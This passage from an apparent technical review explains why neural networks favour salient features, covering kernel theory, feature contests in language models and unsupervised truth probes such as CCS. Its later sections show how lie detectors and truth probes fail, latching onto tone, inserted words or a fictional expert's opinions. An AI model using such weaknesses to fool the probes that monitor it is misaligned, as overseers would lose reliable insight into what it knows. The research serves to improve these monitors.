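Lim and colleagues' measure uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how much a small training step on one input changes the output on another. Any set of labels can be written as a weighted sum of the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, patterns that each have an eigenvalue λ. If the kernel stays constant during training, the error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

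Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks on data that form clusters. If the cluster averages are perpendicular, the eigenvalue for cluster *k* is

$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k\,|\mu_k|^2$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $|\mu_k|$ is the length of its average, and σ² is the variance within clusters. Shortcuts have large eigenvalues in this theory because most training examples belong to clusters that fit the shortcut.

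The theory also covers the finished network. At the centre of a cluster, where the ideal output has size 1, the trained network's output has size

$$\frac{\pi_k|\mu_k|^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k|\mu_k|^2}$$

Suppose two clusters have averages of length 1, and one holds 45% of the data while the other holds 5%. If σ² is 0.1, the outputs are 0.82 and 0.33, so the common cluster keeps its advantage. If the clusters have no internal variation (σ² = 0), both outputs reach 1, even though the network still learns the common cluster first.

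For real networks, the researchers score a candidate labelling **g** by how well it lines up with the top eigenfunctions:

$$A = \frac{\mathbf{g}^\top K\,\mathbf{g}}{|\mathbf{g}|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

Here *K* is the kernel computed on a sample of training inputs, and $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If *K* has only two eigenvalues, 8 and 6, a labelling that matches the first eigenfunction scores 0.8 and one that matches the second scores 0.6.

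On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the trained networks had predicted, which weakens this evidence. The differences were also small. After 1,000 training steps with the usual loss, the gap was 0.015 on Waterbirds, with a spread of 0.045 over five runs, and 0.020 on CelebA, with a spread of 0.016.

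In another of their experiments, which is more convincing, networks had to tell dogs from cats when fur colour nearly always predicted the species. In a network that started from random weights, the colour-based label scored higher and the network relied on it. In a network pretrained on ordinary photographs that included dogs and cats, the true label scored higher and the network relied mainly on it.

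The researchers also report a case where the measure fails. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. The label "water background" scored lower than the true label, and the network learned it more slowly at first, but the finished network's answers were closer to the background label. The network began by labeling every image a landbird, which was right for 78% of them. The true label looked easy to learn because it mostly agreed with that constant answer. This distorted the ranking of the two labels, even though the constant answer was not one of the features being compared.

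A second limitation they mention is that the weight a linear network ends up giving to a direction can shrink as the signal grows, so the feature with the larger eigenvalue can have the smaller weight. This may matter less than the first limitation, because a larger signal needs less weight to have the same effect. In the formula for the output at a cluster's centre, the features rank in the same order as their eigenvalues.

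### Early patterns may just be common ones

Language models seem to learn simple statistics first. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe evidence that a model's early predictions resemble the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of triples. They suggest that models may fundamentally favour patterns that occur unusually often in the training data. Simple patterns would then come first only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common.

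The kernel theory allows this because the eigenvalue depends on a cluster's share of the data and its squared length only through their product. Doubling the cluster's share therefore has the same effect on the eigenvalue as doubling its squared length.

However, frequency within the training set can't explain which feature a model relies on when the data are perfectly confounded, because the two features occur equally often. Every image in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments had both a colour and a shape, and the models still relied more on colour. The objection is stronger for pretrained models. One feature may be easier for a language model to extract because it appeared more often in the pretraining data, and a count of occurrences might then predict reliance as well as any measure of simplicity.

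### When the slower feature takes over

Imperfect confounding gives the slower feature a chance to catch up. Fazla and Hashemi calculate which feature leads at the start of training. They write $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ for the strengths of the competing and intended features, and α for the share of training examples on which the two agree. The competing feature leads at first if

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

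In the linear model above, the strengths are the squared sizes, 9 for language and 1 for code. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 passages, the two features agree on 950, so α is 0.95 and the left side is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. Language leads easily, and would even if the two agreed on only 56% of the passages. While language leads, training worsens the model's answers on the English code passages.

Fazla and Hashemi prove this only for an initial period of training, and the lead may not last. Continuing the linear model example with the same numbers gives these contributions.

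| Training time | Language | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 3.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

*In one unit of time, a model with only the code feature would remove 63% of its error.*

The 50 exceptions keep producing errors that only the code feature can remove, so the learner eventually relies on code alone. Reliance on language peaks at about time 0.4, and code takes roughly eight times as long to catch up. With no exceptions, the 9 to 1 split is permanent. A large network can instead memorize the exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did, which removes the error without the network learning the slower feature.

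LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a nonlinear case. Each input is a list of *d* values, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR rule), so neither value predicts the label on its own. The third value is a shortcut that matches the label on all but a share *q* of the examples.

A two-layer network provably learns the shortcut first. At the start, both features grow by a similar factor at each step, but the shortcut also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √*d*. Once the shortcut produces large margins, gradient starvation holds back the learning of the XOR feature. If cases where the shortcut disagrees with the label become rare enough as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 0% on those cases and to 100% on the rest. This holds even with about as much data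 as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

When exceptions are more common, the network can learn XOR later. LaBonte and Muthukumar study this case with simulations and an idealized calculation for a single hidden unit. In the calculation, the shortcut settles at a fixed strength, and the XOR feature then grows at the rate

$$R = 2q(1 - q)\ln\frac{1 - q}{q}$$

If the XOR feature starts at a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. In the simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned to classify ordinary examples and exceptions correctly. Some of its hidden units still responded to the shortcut, while others responded to XOR.

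The same change of control can happen with images. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early but the digit dominated later. Adding random noise to the images helped colour keep its lead, and computing each update from fewer examples weakened that lead. In their theory, updates based on the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while updates based on small batches favour the intended feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, so it doesn't explain how a network would discover the feature that is learned more slowly.

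### Changing the optimizer changes the winner

Dragutinović and colleagues reversed which of two features a network relied on by changing the optimizer while keeping the data the same. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, in a position that identified the digit, so the pixel and the digit's shape were perfectly confounded. In the conflict cases, the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. They trained the same type of network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Muon, and tested both throughout training.

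With SGD, the network relied almost entirely on the digit's shape for a long time before it began to use the pixel, and its final answers on conflict cases followed the digit more often. With Muon, the network began to use the pixel earlier and ended up following the pixel more often than the digit.

Deep linear theory suggests that this happens because gradient descent makes the largest changes along the strongest directions, while Muon rescales each update to be about the same size in all its directions. For modes with strengths of 9 and 1, gradient descent takes about nine times as long to learn the weak mode as the strong one. A simplified version of Muon learns both at the same speed and finishes the weak mode in a third of the time it needs for the strong one, because the weak mode has less distance to cover.

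Which optimizer did better depended on how bright the pixel was. When the pixel was faint, the SGD network became better than the Muon network at reading digits that had no pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD, because the pixel became the stronger feature and SGD concentrated on it. The rule for using the pixel was always simple, so the size of its signal seems to have mattered more here than the simplicity of the rule.

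This experiment also shows that the feature learned first is sometimes the one the trainer wants. The SGD network classified plain digits most accurately partway through training, before it had learned much about the pixel. Stopping early would have preserved reliance on the intended feature here, but on the shortcut in the XOR simulations.

### Features that are present but unused

A network that relies on the first feature it learned may still have learned the second. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They took networks that relied on shortcuts and retrained only the last layer, using a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This was often enough to make the networks rely on the intended feature, so the earlier layers must already have represented it.

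LaBonte and Muthukumar note that retraining the last layer depends on the network having learned both features, an assumption theory had not justified. Their simulations in which exceptions were common fit this assumption, since separate hidden units carried the two features. Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with bits is a counterexample, because probes could barely detect the hard feature when the network wasn't using it. A new last layer would have had almost no information about that feature.

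Pretraining may explain much of the difference. Kirichenko and colleagues' image networks had usually been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, so they could already represent birds before they saw the confounded data. Hermann and Lampinen's network started from random weights and had to learn the parity from examples that also contained an easier feature. When a pretrained model relies on the wrong feature, then, the only problem may be that its last layer gives the intended feature too little weight. Correcting that weight still takes examples on which the two features disagree, because a new last layer trained on perfectly confounded data could again rely on the wrong feature.

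## Head-to-head contests between text features

Researchers have used size, extractability, simplicity and order of learning to predict which of two features a learner will rely on. A more direct approach is to run many contests between features and look for a pattern in the results. If the same features keep winning, past results can predict new ones even when nobody knows the cause.

### What GPT-3 followed when the examples were ambiguous

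Si and colleagues ran such contests with prompts of 16 examples in which both features predicted the label. In one case, label 1 went to positive film reviews and label 0 to negative restaurant reviews, so a model could rely on either sentiment or subject. They tested the model on 1,200 cases where the two features pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and averaged the results over three random sets of examples. They shuffled the examples and corrected for any general tendency to favour one label.

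Each contest included the feature that the dataset's original labels recorded. The table shows how often each version of GPT-3 followed that feature.

| Original feature | Competing feature | First version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Final punctuation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment of a review | Film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
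| Whether one sentence implies another | Word overlap | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to a yes/no question | Average of four features | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | Average of all features tested | 45.8% | 45.9% |

The instruction-tuned version followed the original feature more often in every row except the last, where nothing changed. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training may have included similar tasks. If so, a feature can become salient because the model has practised using it. The two versions also differed in their pretraining data, so instruction tuning may not explain the whole change.

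A low score for a feature doesn't always show that the model prefers another. When Si and colleagues replaced half of the examples with conflict cases labelled by whether one sentence implied the other, the first version still followed that feature only 53.2% of the time, possibly because it couldn't work out the implication from a prompt. The instruction-tuned version reached 77.5%.

The researchers also tried to make the models use the competing feature. Telling the first version which feature to use reduced its average use of that feature from 46.9% to 44.5%. The same instructions raised the second version's use from 30.5% to 54.7%.

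Two features that lost heavily to sentiment responded very differently to counterexamples. Replacing eight of the sixteen examples with reviews labelled by subject rather than sentiment made the instruction-tuned version follow subject on 99.3% of conflict cases, up from 7.6%. Doing the same for punctuation raised its score only from 0.9% to 2.0%. Adding an explanation after each example that pointed out the final punctuation mark raised the score to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. At least in prompts, how heavily a feature loses is therefore a poor guide to how easily a trainer can reverse the result.

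These contests can't produce a full ranking, because one side was always the dataset's original feature. They can't show whether punctuation would beat length, for example. Warstadt and colleagues likewise paired linguistic features only with surface features.

### Testing almost every pair of 37 features

In 2026, researchers tested 37 text features against each other in almost every possible pair. Each feature had two values, such as Spanish or English.

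| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Surface | Source code, many exact numbers, frequent negation |
| Style | Language, technical jargon, emotional tone, confident or hedged claims |
| Structure | Questions, instructions, telling a story, arguing for a position |
| Content and behaviour | False claims, harmful advice, sycophancy, refusal, the writer mentioning that it is an AI |
| Planted marks | A random string, a particular emoji, all capitals, leetspeak (digits in place of some letters) |

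Sycophancy here means a reply that goes along with a user's false claim. The 37 features make 666 pairs, and the researchers could build all four cells of the grid for 663 of them. They ran each of these pairs in two orientations, for a total of 1,326 contests. For example, the training data might contain Spanish code and English prose in one orientation, and English code and Spanish prose in the other.

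The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and a program added marks such as leetspeak. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked that each passage had the right value of both features. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so topic could not predict the label. The researchers matched passage lengths in the conflict cases.

They trained three kinds of classifier using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model.

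- For fine-tuning, the model read a passage and a question asking whether it belonged to category X or Y. Training adjusted all of the model's weights to make it give the right letter.
- A passage-averaged probe used the original model's activations, averaged over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage.
- A decision-token probe used the original model's activations at the last token of the question, just before the model would answer.

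### A rating for each feature

The researchers measured each result by its margin, which they call the *feature difference*. In each of the two conflict cells, let $a_c$ be the answer that feature A implies and $b_c$ the answer that B implies. The margin is

$$D_{AB} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{2}\;\underset{x \in c}{\text{mean}}\;\ln\frac{P(a_c \mid x)}{P(b_c \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the *nat*. A margin of 0 means neither feature wins, and a classifier that gives A's answer a probability of 99% scores 4.6 nats. If a classifier gives the language rule's answer a probability of 99.9% on Spanish prose and 95% on English code, the two scores are 6.9 and 2.9 nats, and language wins by their average, 4.9 nats.

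A classifier that gives the same answer whatever it reads also has a margin of 0, because its scores in the two cells cancel.

The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its *strength*, chosen so that differences in strength match the margins as closely as possible:

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B$$

They found the strengths by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors over all pairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that language beats code by 6 nats, code beats lying by 7, and language beats lying by 10. No set of strengths fits these margins exactly, because the first two imply that language should beat lying by 13. The best fit gives language 5.3, code 0.3 and lying −5.7, which predicts margins of 5, 6 and 11.

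As with chess ratings, only the differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing.

To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, refitted the strengths on the rest, and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in margins predicted ($R^2$) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Correct winner predicted | 92.4% | 96.5% |
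| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each of the last two rows. Simple properties of the text don't explain the results, since length predicted the winner 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did so 50% of the time. A predictor based on which words appear in the passages reached about 67%. Some features, such as language and code, naturally come with different vocabularies.

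### What predicts a feature's strength

The ratings show that the classifiers' preferences are consistent, but not why they prefer one feature to another. A feature that has never been in a contest also has no rating. When the researchers left out the contest between language and code, they could still rate both features from dozens of other results. A trainer with a new feature would have to run new contests or use a measure that doesn't depend on them.

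The contest results could not affect the mean activation difference, because the researchers calculated it from the original model's activations on balanced data. This difference predicted the strengths of the passage-averaged probes well, even for odd features such as leetspeak, all capitals and random strings.

The nearest-centroid calculation predicts this result. The researchers also used logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps a probe close to a nearest-centroid classifier.

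Fine-tuning was harder to predict. The rank correlation between strength and mean activation difference was 0.63 when the researchers averaged activations over the passage, and 0.85 when they used the decision token. If both quantities follow bell curves, 0.63 means the measure puts about 72% of pairs in the same order as the fitted strengths, and 0.85 means about 83%.

Planted marks caused much of the mismatch, because fine-tuned models relied on them far more than their average effect on the activations would suggest. If a random string takes up 5 tokens in a passage of 200 and changes the activations only there, averaging over the passage divides its effect by 40, but a fine-tuned model can still learn to detect those 5 tokens. By the decision token, the model has already gathered information from the whole passage, which may be why measurements there work better. The researchers suspected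 a similar explanation but could not confirm it.

Decision-token probes also outperformed passage-averaged probes on three other models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B). The decision-token rankings of features had correlations of 0.86 to 0.89 with the ranking from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for the passage-averaged rankings.

Which feature a probe relies on also depends on the layer it reads. The language of a passage was strong in the early layers and strongest near the end, but much weaker in the middle. Whether the passage argued for a position showed the opposite pattern. A probe on a middle layer could therefore rely on a different feature from a probe on the last layer, even if both were trained on the same passages.

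### Why lying and sycophancy rank low

Leetspeak and language, which show in nearly every word, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and AI self-reference were among the weakest. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference also stayed near the bottom for probes at every layer.

In one contest, emotional tone competed with lying. After fine-tuning, the model read an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It followed tone rather than lying by 5.6 nats, a probability of more than 99%. A lie detector trained on such data would therefore detect emotional writing instead of lies.

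Lying might rank low in a small model because the model can't recognize many false claims. The researchers repeated these contests with a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After fine-tuning, it relied more than the small model on every safety-related feature. The increase was largest for harmful advice, and the other safety-related features remained weak. When prompted to classify passages by whether they contained false claims, the larger model often did so. An inability to recognize false claims therefore can't fully explain why lying still ranked low.

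### What changes the winner

Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned model rely on it more. This worked for most of the features that had been losing, but the model relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when they were named. Results from passage-averaged probes hardly changed. The instruction came before the passage, so it could have changed how the model represented the text, but it seems to have mainly changed how the model answered.

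The researchers also made losing features more intense, for example by rewriting passages so that every sentence was an outrageous lie. On average, this moved the fine-tuned models 3.7 nats towards the losing feature and the probes 0.22 nats. The added intensity reversed 58% of the near-ties in fine-tuning and one of the 663 probe contests. Decisive fine-tuning contests, with margins of 10 to 30 nats, kept the same winner.

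This result seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that amplifying a feature makes a network rely on it more, but they multiplied the feature's signal directly in the input. Making a lie more outrageous may hardly change the average activations that a probe uses, even though it makes the lie more obvious to a person.

With both probes and fine-tuning, counterexamples made learners more likely to rely on the weaker feature, and the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the training data. The compression theory predicts roughly this, because each error that a rule makes adds to the length of the compressed data. In the earlier calculation, cutting the share of English code from 5% to 0.5% increased the amount of data needed about sixfold, but the number of counterexamples needed fell only from about 415 to 245.

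Earlier experiments could not easily distinguish the effect of the number of counterexamples from that of their share of the training data, because their training sets had a fixed size. In one of Warstadt and colleagues' contests, a rule about irregular past-tense verbs competed with a rule about capitalization. The public version of RoBERTa adopted the verb rule when 10 of its 10,000 training sentences (0.1%) were counterexamples.

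A larger intervention added a third cell of the grid to the training data, labelled by the weaker, intended feature. If the training data contain Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, with label 1 only for the code, the language rule no longer fits. This moved nearly every contest 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. In 69% of cases, the classifier also handled the fourth cell (English code in this example) correctly. It usually failed when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related behaviours. When the competing feature was leetspeak, the third cell made almost no difference.

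Three cells still don't determine the rule, because both "answer 1 if the passage is code" and "answer 1 if the passage is code and in Spanish" fit them. The two rules disagree only on English code, the missing cell. Some classifiers may have failed on English code because they learned the combined rule, even if they no longer relied on language alone.

Developers can also intervene inside the model. In *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt (2025) removed unwanted concepts from a model so that it would learn to answer one of two multiple-choice questions and ignore the other. This worked in 10 of 16 scenarios.

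Reversing the correlation sometimes changed the winner too. The fine-tuned model relied on mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, but on confidence when the pairing was reversed. The winner also changed in the contests between sycophancy and hedging and between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses.

A single strength per feature can't explain such reversals, because it predicts the same margin in both orientations. The reversals usually involved features with correlated directions in the activations, but many correlated features showed no reversal, and the researchers found no rule that predicted the reversals. Probes almost never reversed, which fits the nearest-centroid calculation, where the overlap between the two features cancels out in both orientations.

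### Do the same features win in other models and kinds of training?

The researchers repeated 100 of the contests in four other models from three families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probe rankings were almost identical to those for Qwen3-1.7B, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The fine-tuning rankings were less similar, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92, and the largest model had the lowest correlation.

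The methods agreed with each other less than the models did. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe and fine-tuning rankings of the 37 features had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.87 in an earlier version with 21 features. Many of the features added later were planted marks and safety-related behaviours, on which the two methods disagree most. How well a probe predicts fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the choice of features.

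The researchers also used the 21 features to check whether the same features won when the model learned something other than a category label. For example, they could train a model to reply cheerfully to one class of passages and gloomily to the other, and see which feature determined its tone in conflict cases. They scored agreement with the earlier classifier from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relation. The average score was 0.80, so the replies followed the same feature as the classifier about 90% of the time.

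| What the model learned | Score | Replies that followed the classifier's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting behaviours, such as cheerful or gloomy replies | 0.80 | 90% |
| Whether to refuse | 0.83 | 92% |
| Whether to be cautious | 0.60 | 80% |
| Whether to disclose something | 0.56 | 78% |

*The last column converts the scores to percentages.*

*Direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, gave nearly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning, with scores of 0.80 and 0.81. The researchers also trained reward models on comparisons in which the better answers had a particular style. The style features that had won the labelling contests tended to control these models' scores.

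These checks suggest that a feature's advantage can carry over from labels to behaviour. But the behaviour and preference-optimization results come from pairs with a clear winner, where agreement is easiest to get. They also don't include an agent that learns by trial and error, whose actions affect the data it learns from.

Putting the training examples in the prompt, as Si and colleagues did, gave a similar ranking to fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.63 over 32 pairs, but the margins were about a sixth as large. Qwen3-1.7B could barely learn a classification task from a prompt, so these results are weak evidence about larger models.

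### How far to trust the results

Fine-tuning gave unstable results when two features were nearly tied. In about 40% of these runs, the model gave the same answer to nearly every passage and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature won. The ratings are therefore more useful for identifying large mismatches than for choosing between two features of similar strength.

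An automated AI research system did much of the work, although a person designed the experiments and wrote up the results. The checks were mainly reading the system's reports, running an AI reviewer, and confirming that the code reproduced the main numbers. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

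The author is most concerned that language models both wrote and checked the passages. A program can add leetspeak to every passage in the same way, but a model asked to write something false or sycophantic may be subtle in one passage and blatant in another. This difference in consistency could explain some of the gap between planted marks and safety-related features. Passages written by people or taken from real conversations might produce a different ranking.

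The ratings also describe contests between only two features, while real training data can contain many that agree with the label. When the researchers extended the design to six features at once, the ratings from pairs did not carry over in any simple way. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less about which features were strong, and how much they disagreed depended on the layer probed.

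## Probes for truth: do low-salience directions spoil generalization?

The contests between text features used features that people can name, but a language model's activations also encode combinations that nobody would think to test, such as whether a statement is either a truth told by Bob or a falsehood told by Alice. Because of these combinations, we might expect probes to fail on almost any new data, yet they often work. Sam Marks, who co-wrote the earlier study of true and false statements, described this puzzle in 2024, and differences in salience seem to resolve most of it.

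### The XOR puzzle

The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is. Let feature *a* be whether a statement is true, and feature *b* be whether Alice made it. If the model represents each feature along one direction, the four combinations form the corners of a rectangle. The XOR groups opposite corners together, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A linear probe can therefore read the XOR only if the model encodes it along a third direction.

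Suppose the model has a direction for the XOR of truth and whether Alice is speaking, and we train a truth probe only on Bob's statements. The XOR always matches truth on Bob's statements, so both fit the training labels equally well, but it is always the opposite of truth on Alice's. If the two directions are equally salient, the probe uses them equally, their contributions cancel on Alice's statements, and accuracy there falls to 50%. The same argument applies to any feature that is constant in training and changes later. Ten features can form 1,013 XORs of two or more features, and each added feature roughly doubles that number.

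Marks doubted that models encode XORs of features and tested this on LLaMA-2-13B. He used 1,500 statements about which country a city is in and 1,500 negated versions, half beginning with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop recovered the XOR of "Alice" and "not" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. Marks got similar results for every other pair of features he tried, including whether a text contained "true" or "false" and whether it ended in "banana" or "shed".

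The XOR was much less prominent than the features it combines. The word "not" showed up along the first principal component and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each part of the model, which erases what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any XOR direction by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases. So training must have produced the XOR direction. It may not appear in every model, though. Another researcher tried a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews, and got at most 75% on the XOR in a preliminary attempt.

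Marks also checked how well truth probes transferred. A probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones. A likely reason is that the XOR of truth and negation has a meaning of its own, namely whether the city is in the country named, which would lead the model to encode it strongly.

### Why a fainter XOR does less damage

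The nearest-centroid calculation shows how much the size of the XOR direction matters. Let $d_a$ be the mean difference for truth and $d_x$ the mean difference for the XOR. The margin is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements. If the two directions are perpendicular, the margin in training is $|d_a|^2 + |d_x|^2$. When *b* changes, the XOR's relationship to truth reverses, and the margin becomes $|d_a|^2 - |d_x|^2$.

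If the two mean differences are equally long, the margin falls to zero. If the XOR's mean difference is half as long, with lengths of 1 and 0.5, the margin falls from 1.25 to 0.75 in squared units but keeps its sign. If it is a tenth as long, the margin falls only from 1.01 to 0.99.

A smaller margin can still reduce accuracy. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, the probe in the second case gets 98.7% right before *b* changes and 91.0% after. When the standard deviation is 0.1, it gets nearly everything right both times.

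The effects of faint directions can also add up. Suppose four features change at once, and the XOR of truth with each of them is half as long as truth's own mean difference. The training margin is then 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the new margin is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If each XOR is a tenth as long, removing the margin takes 100 such changes. This accumulation could be one reason probes tend to get gradually worse as test data become less like the training data.

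### Why would XORs be fainter?

Rohin Shah's prediction that models encode XORs had prompted the experiment. He distinguished *basic* features, which a model computes because they help it predict text, from *derived* features, such as most XORs, which come from combining other features. Shah suggested two reasons why derived features would be less salient.

One explanation is that many XORs are by-products. If a model encodes truth slightly differently when Alice is speaking, a probe can read the XOR from that small difference. In toy experiments, randomly initialized networks encoded XORs by accident only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Shah expected such accidents to become rarer as more features are combined, which would also keep the number of encoded XORs well below the exponential number of possible ones.

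The other explanation is that some XORs are useful, but less useful than basic features, so training gives them smaller activations. For instance, the word "not" reverses the truth of a sentence, and an XOR captures this.

Marks replied that usefulness can't easily explain why a model would encode the XOR of "true" and "banana". A model might compute many combinations in its early layers because it doesn't yet have the information to determine which it will need, but it would then have to stop before computing XORs of XORs. Some combinations also matter enough to deserve high salience, so Marks argued that something in the network must distinguish them from the rest. Shah thought that larger weights for the important features would be enough. Neither could explain why a trained model encodes so many apparently useless XORs so cleanly.

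They also disagreed about whether this is a new kind of failure. Shah saw it as an ordinary spurious correlation between truth and an XOR that matches it in training. Marks thought it was different in practice because there are too many such combinations to balance.

### Probes trained without labels

With labelled data, salience matters only among the features that fit the labels. It has far more influence when truth probes are trained without labels, which some researchers want to do because people may be unable to check what an advanced model knows.

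The best-known method is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It turns each question into a contrast pair. A film review, for example, appears once followed by "the sentiment is positive" and once followed by "the sentiment is negative". The method then subtracts the average activation of all the "positive" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "negative" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. Finally, it trains a linear probe to give each version a probability *p* of being true, by minimizing the sum over all pairs of

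$$\bigl[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize this loss without tracking truth. For any yes/no property *h* of the questions, a probe that outputs *h* for the positive version and 1 − *h* for the negative one has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. A probe for "the review mentions a dog" can therefore satisfy the loss as well as a probe for "the review is positive". Which property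 the probe learns must depend on something other than the loss, such as which feature is most prominent in the activations.

To test this, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla-70B had classified the sentiment of the original film reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra words. Two simpler methods, which split the activations along their top principal component or into two clusters, detected the inserted word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, identified the word with 100% accuracy.

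This result puzzled Marks, because both versions of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only that word would give both the same probability. Shah explained that the probe was detecting the XOR of the inserted word and the answer, "positive" or "negative". Subtracting the averages removes the answer's own direction but leaves this XOR. The intended feature has the same form, since a statement about a review is true when the answer matches the review's sentiment. The probe can therefore learn either combination, and it usually learns the more prominent one.

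A more realistic distractor had a similar effect. The researchers added a fictional expert, Alice, with a random opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention was enough for the models Chinchilla and T5-11B, but a version of T5 trained to follow instructions required several. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, because they could have just detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

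In a subtler version, Alice answered questions about the topic of a text but always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right ones.

The exceptions also fit the salience account. When the researchers inserted "Banana" and "Shed" into a topic classification task, the right answer lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the inserted word along the second, and the simpler methods found the right answer. Probes trained with labels did well in all of these experiments, so the information needed to find the right answer was present throughout.

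### Removing the prominent feature

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why CCS favours features with high variance. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of a pair's two versions along some direction, each with an average of zero. The variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

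This is large when both versions are far from zero and on opposite sides of it. A probe can be confident and consistent under the same conditions, so it can easily reach a low loss along a direction with high variance.

Their remedy, *cluster normalization*, removes prominent distractors before training.

1. Average the activations of the two versions of each pair. The average contains the inserted word but, ideally, nothing about which version is true.
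2. Group the averages into clusters, which tend to form around the most prominent features, such as "Banana" and "Shed".
3. Within each cluster, normalize the "positive" and "negative" versions separately.
4. Train the unsupervised probe on the result.

The inserted word is the same throughout a cluster, so its XOR with the answer is the same for every "positive" version in that cluster, and subtracting the cluster's average removes it. The subtraction keeps the information about whether a version is true, because that still varies within the cluster. The table gives the accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

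| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random word | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

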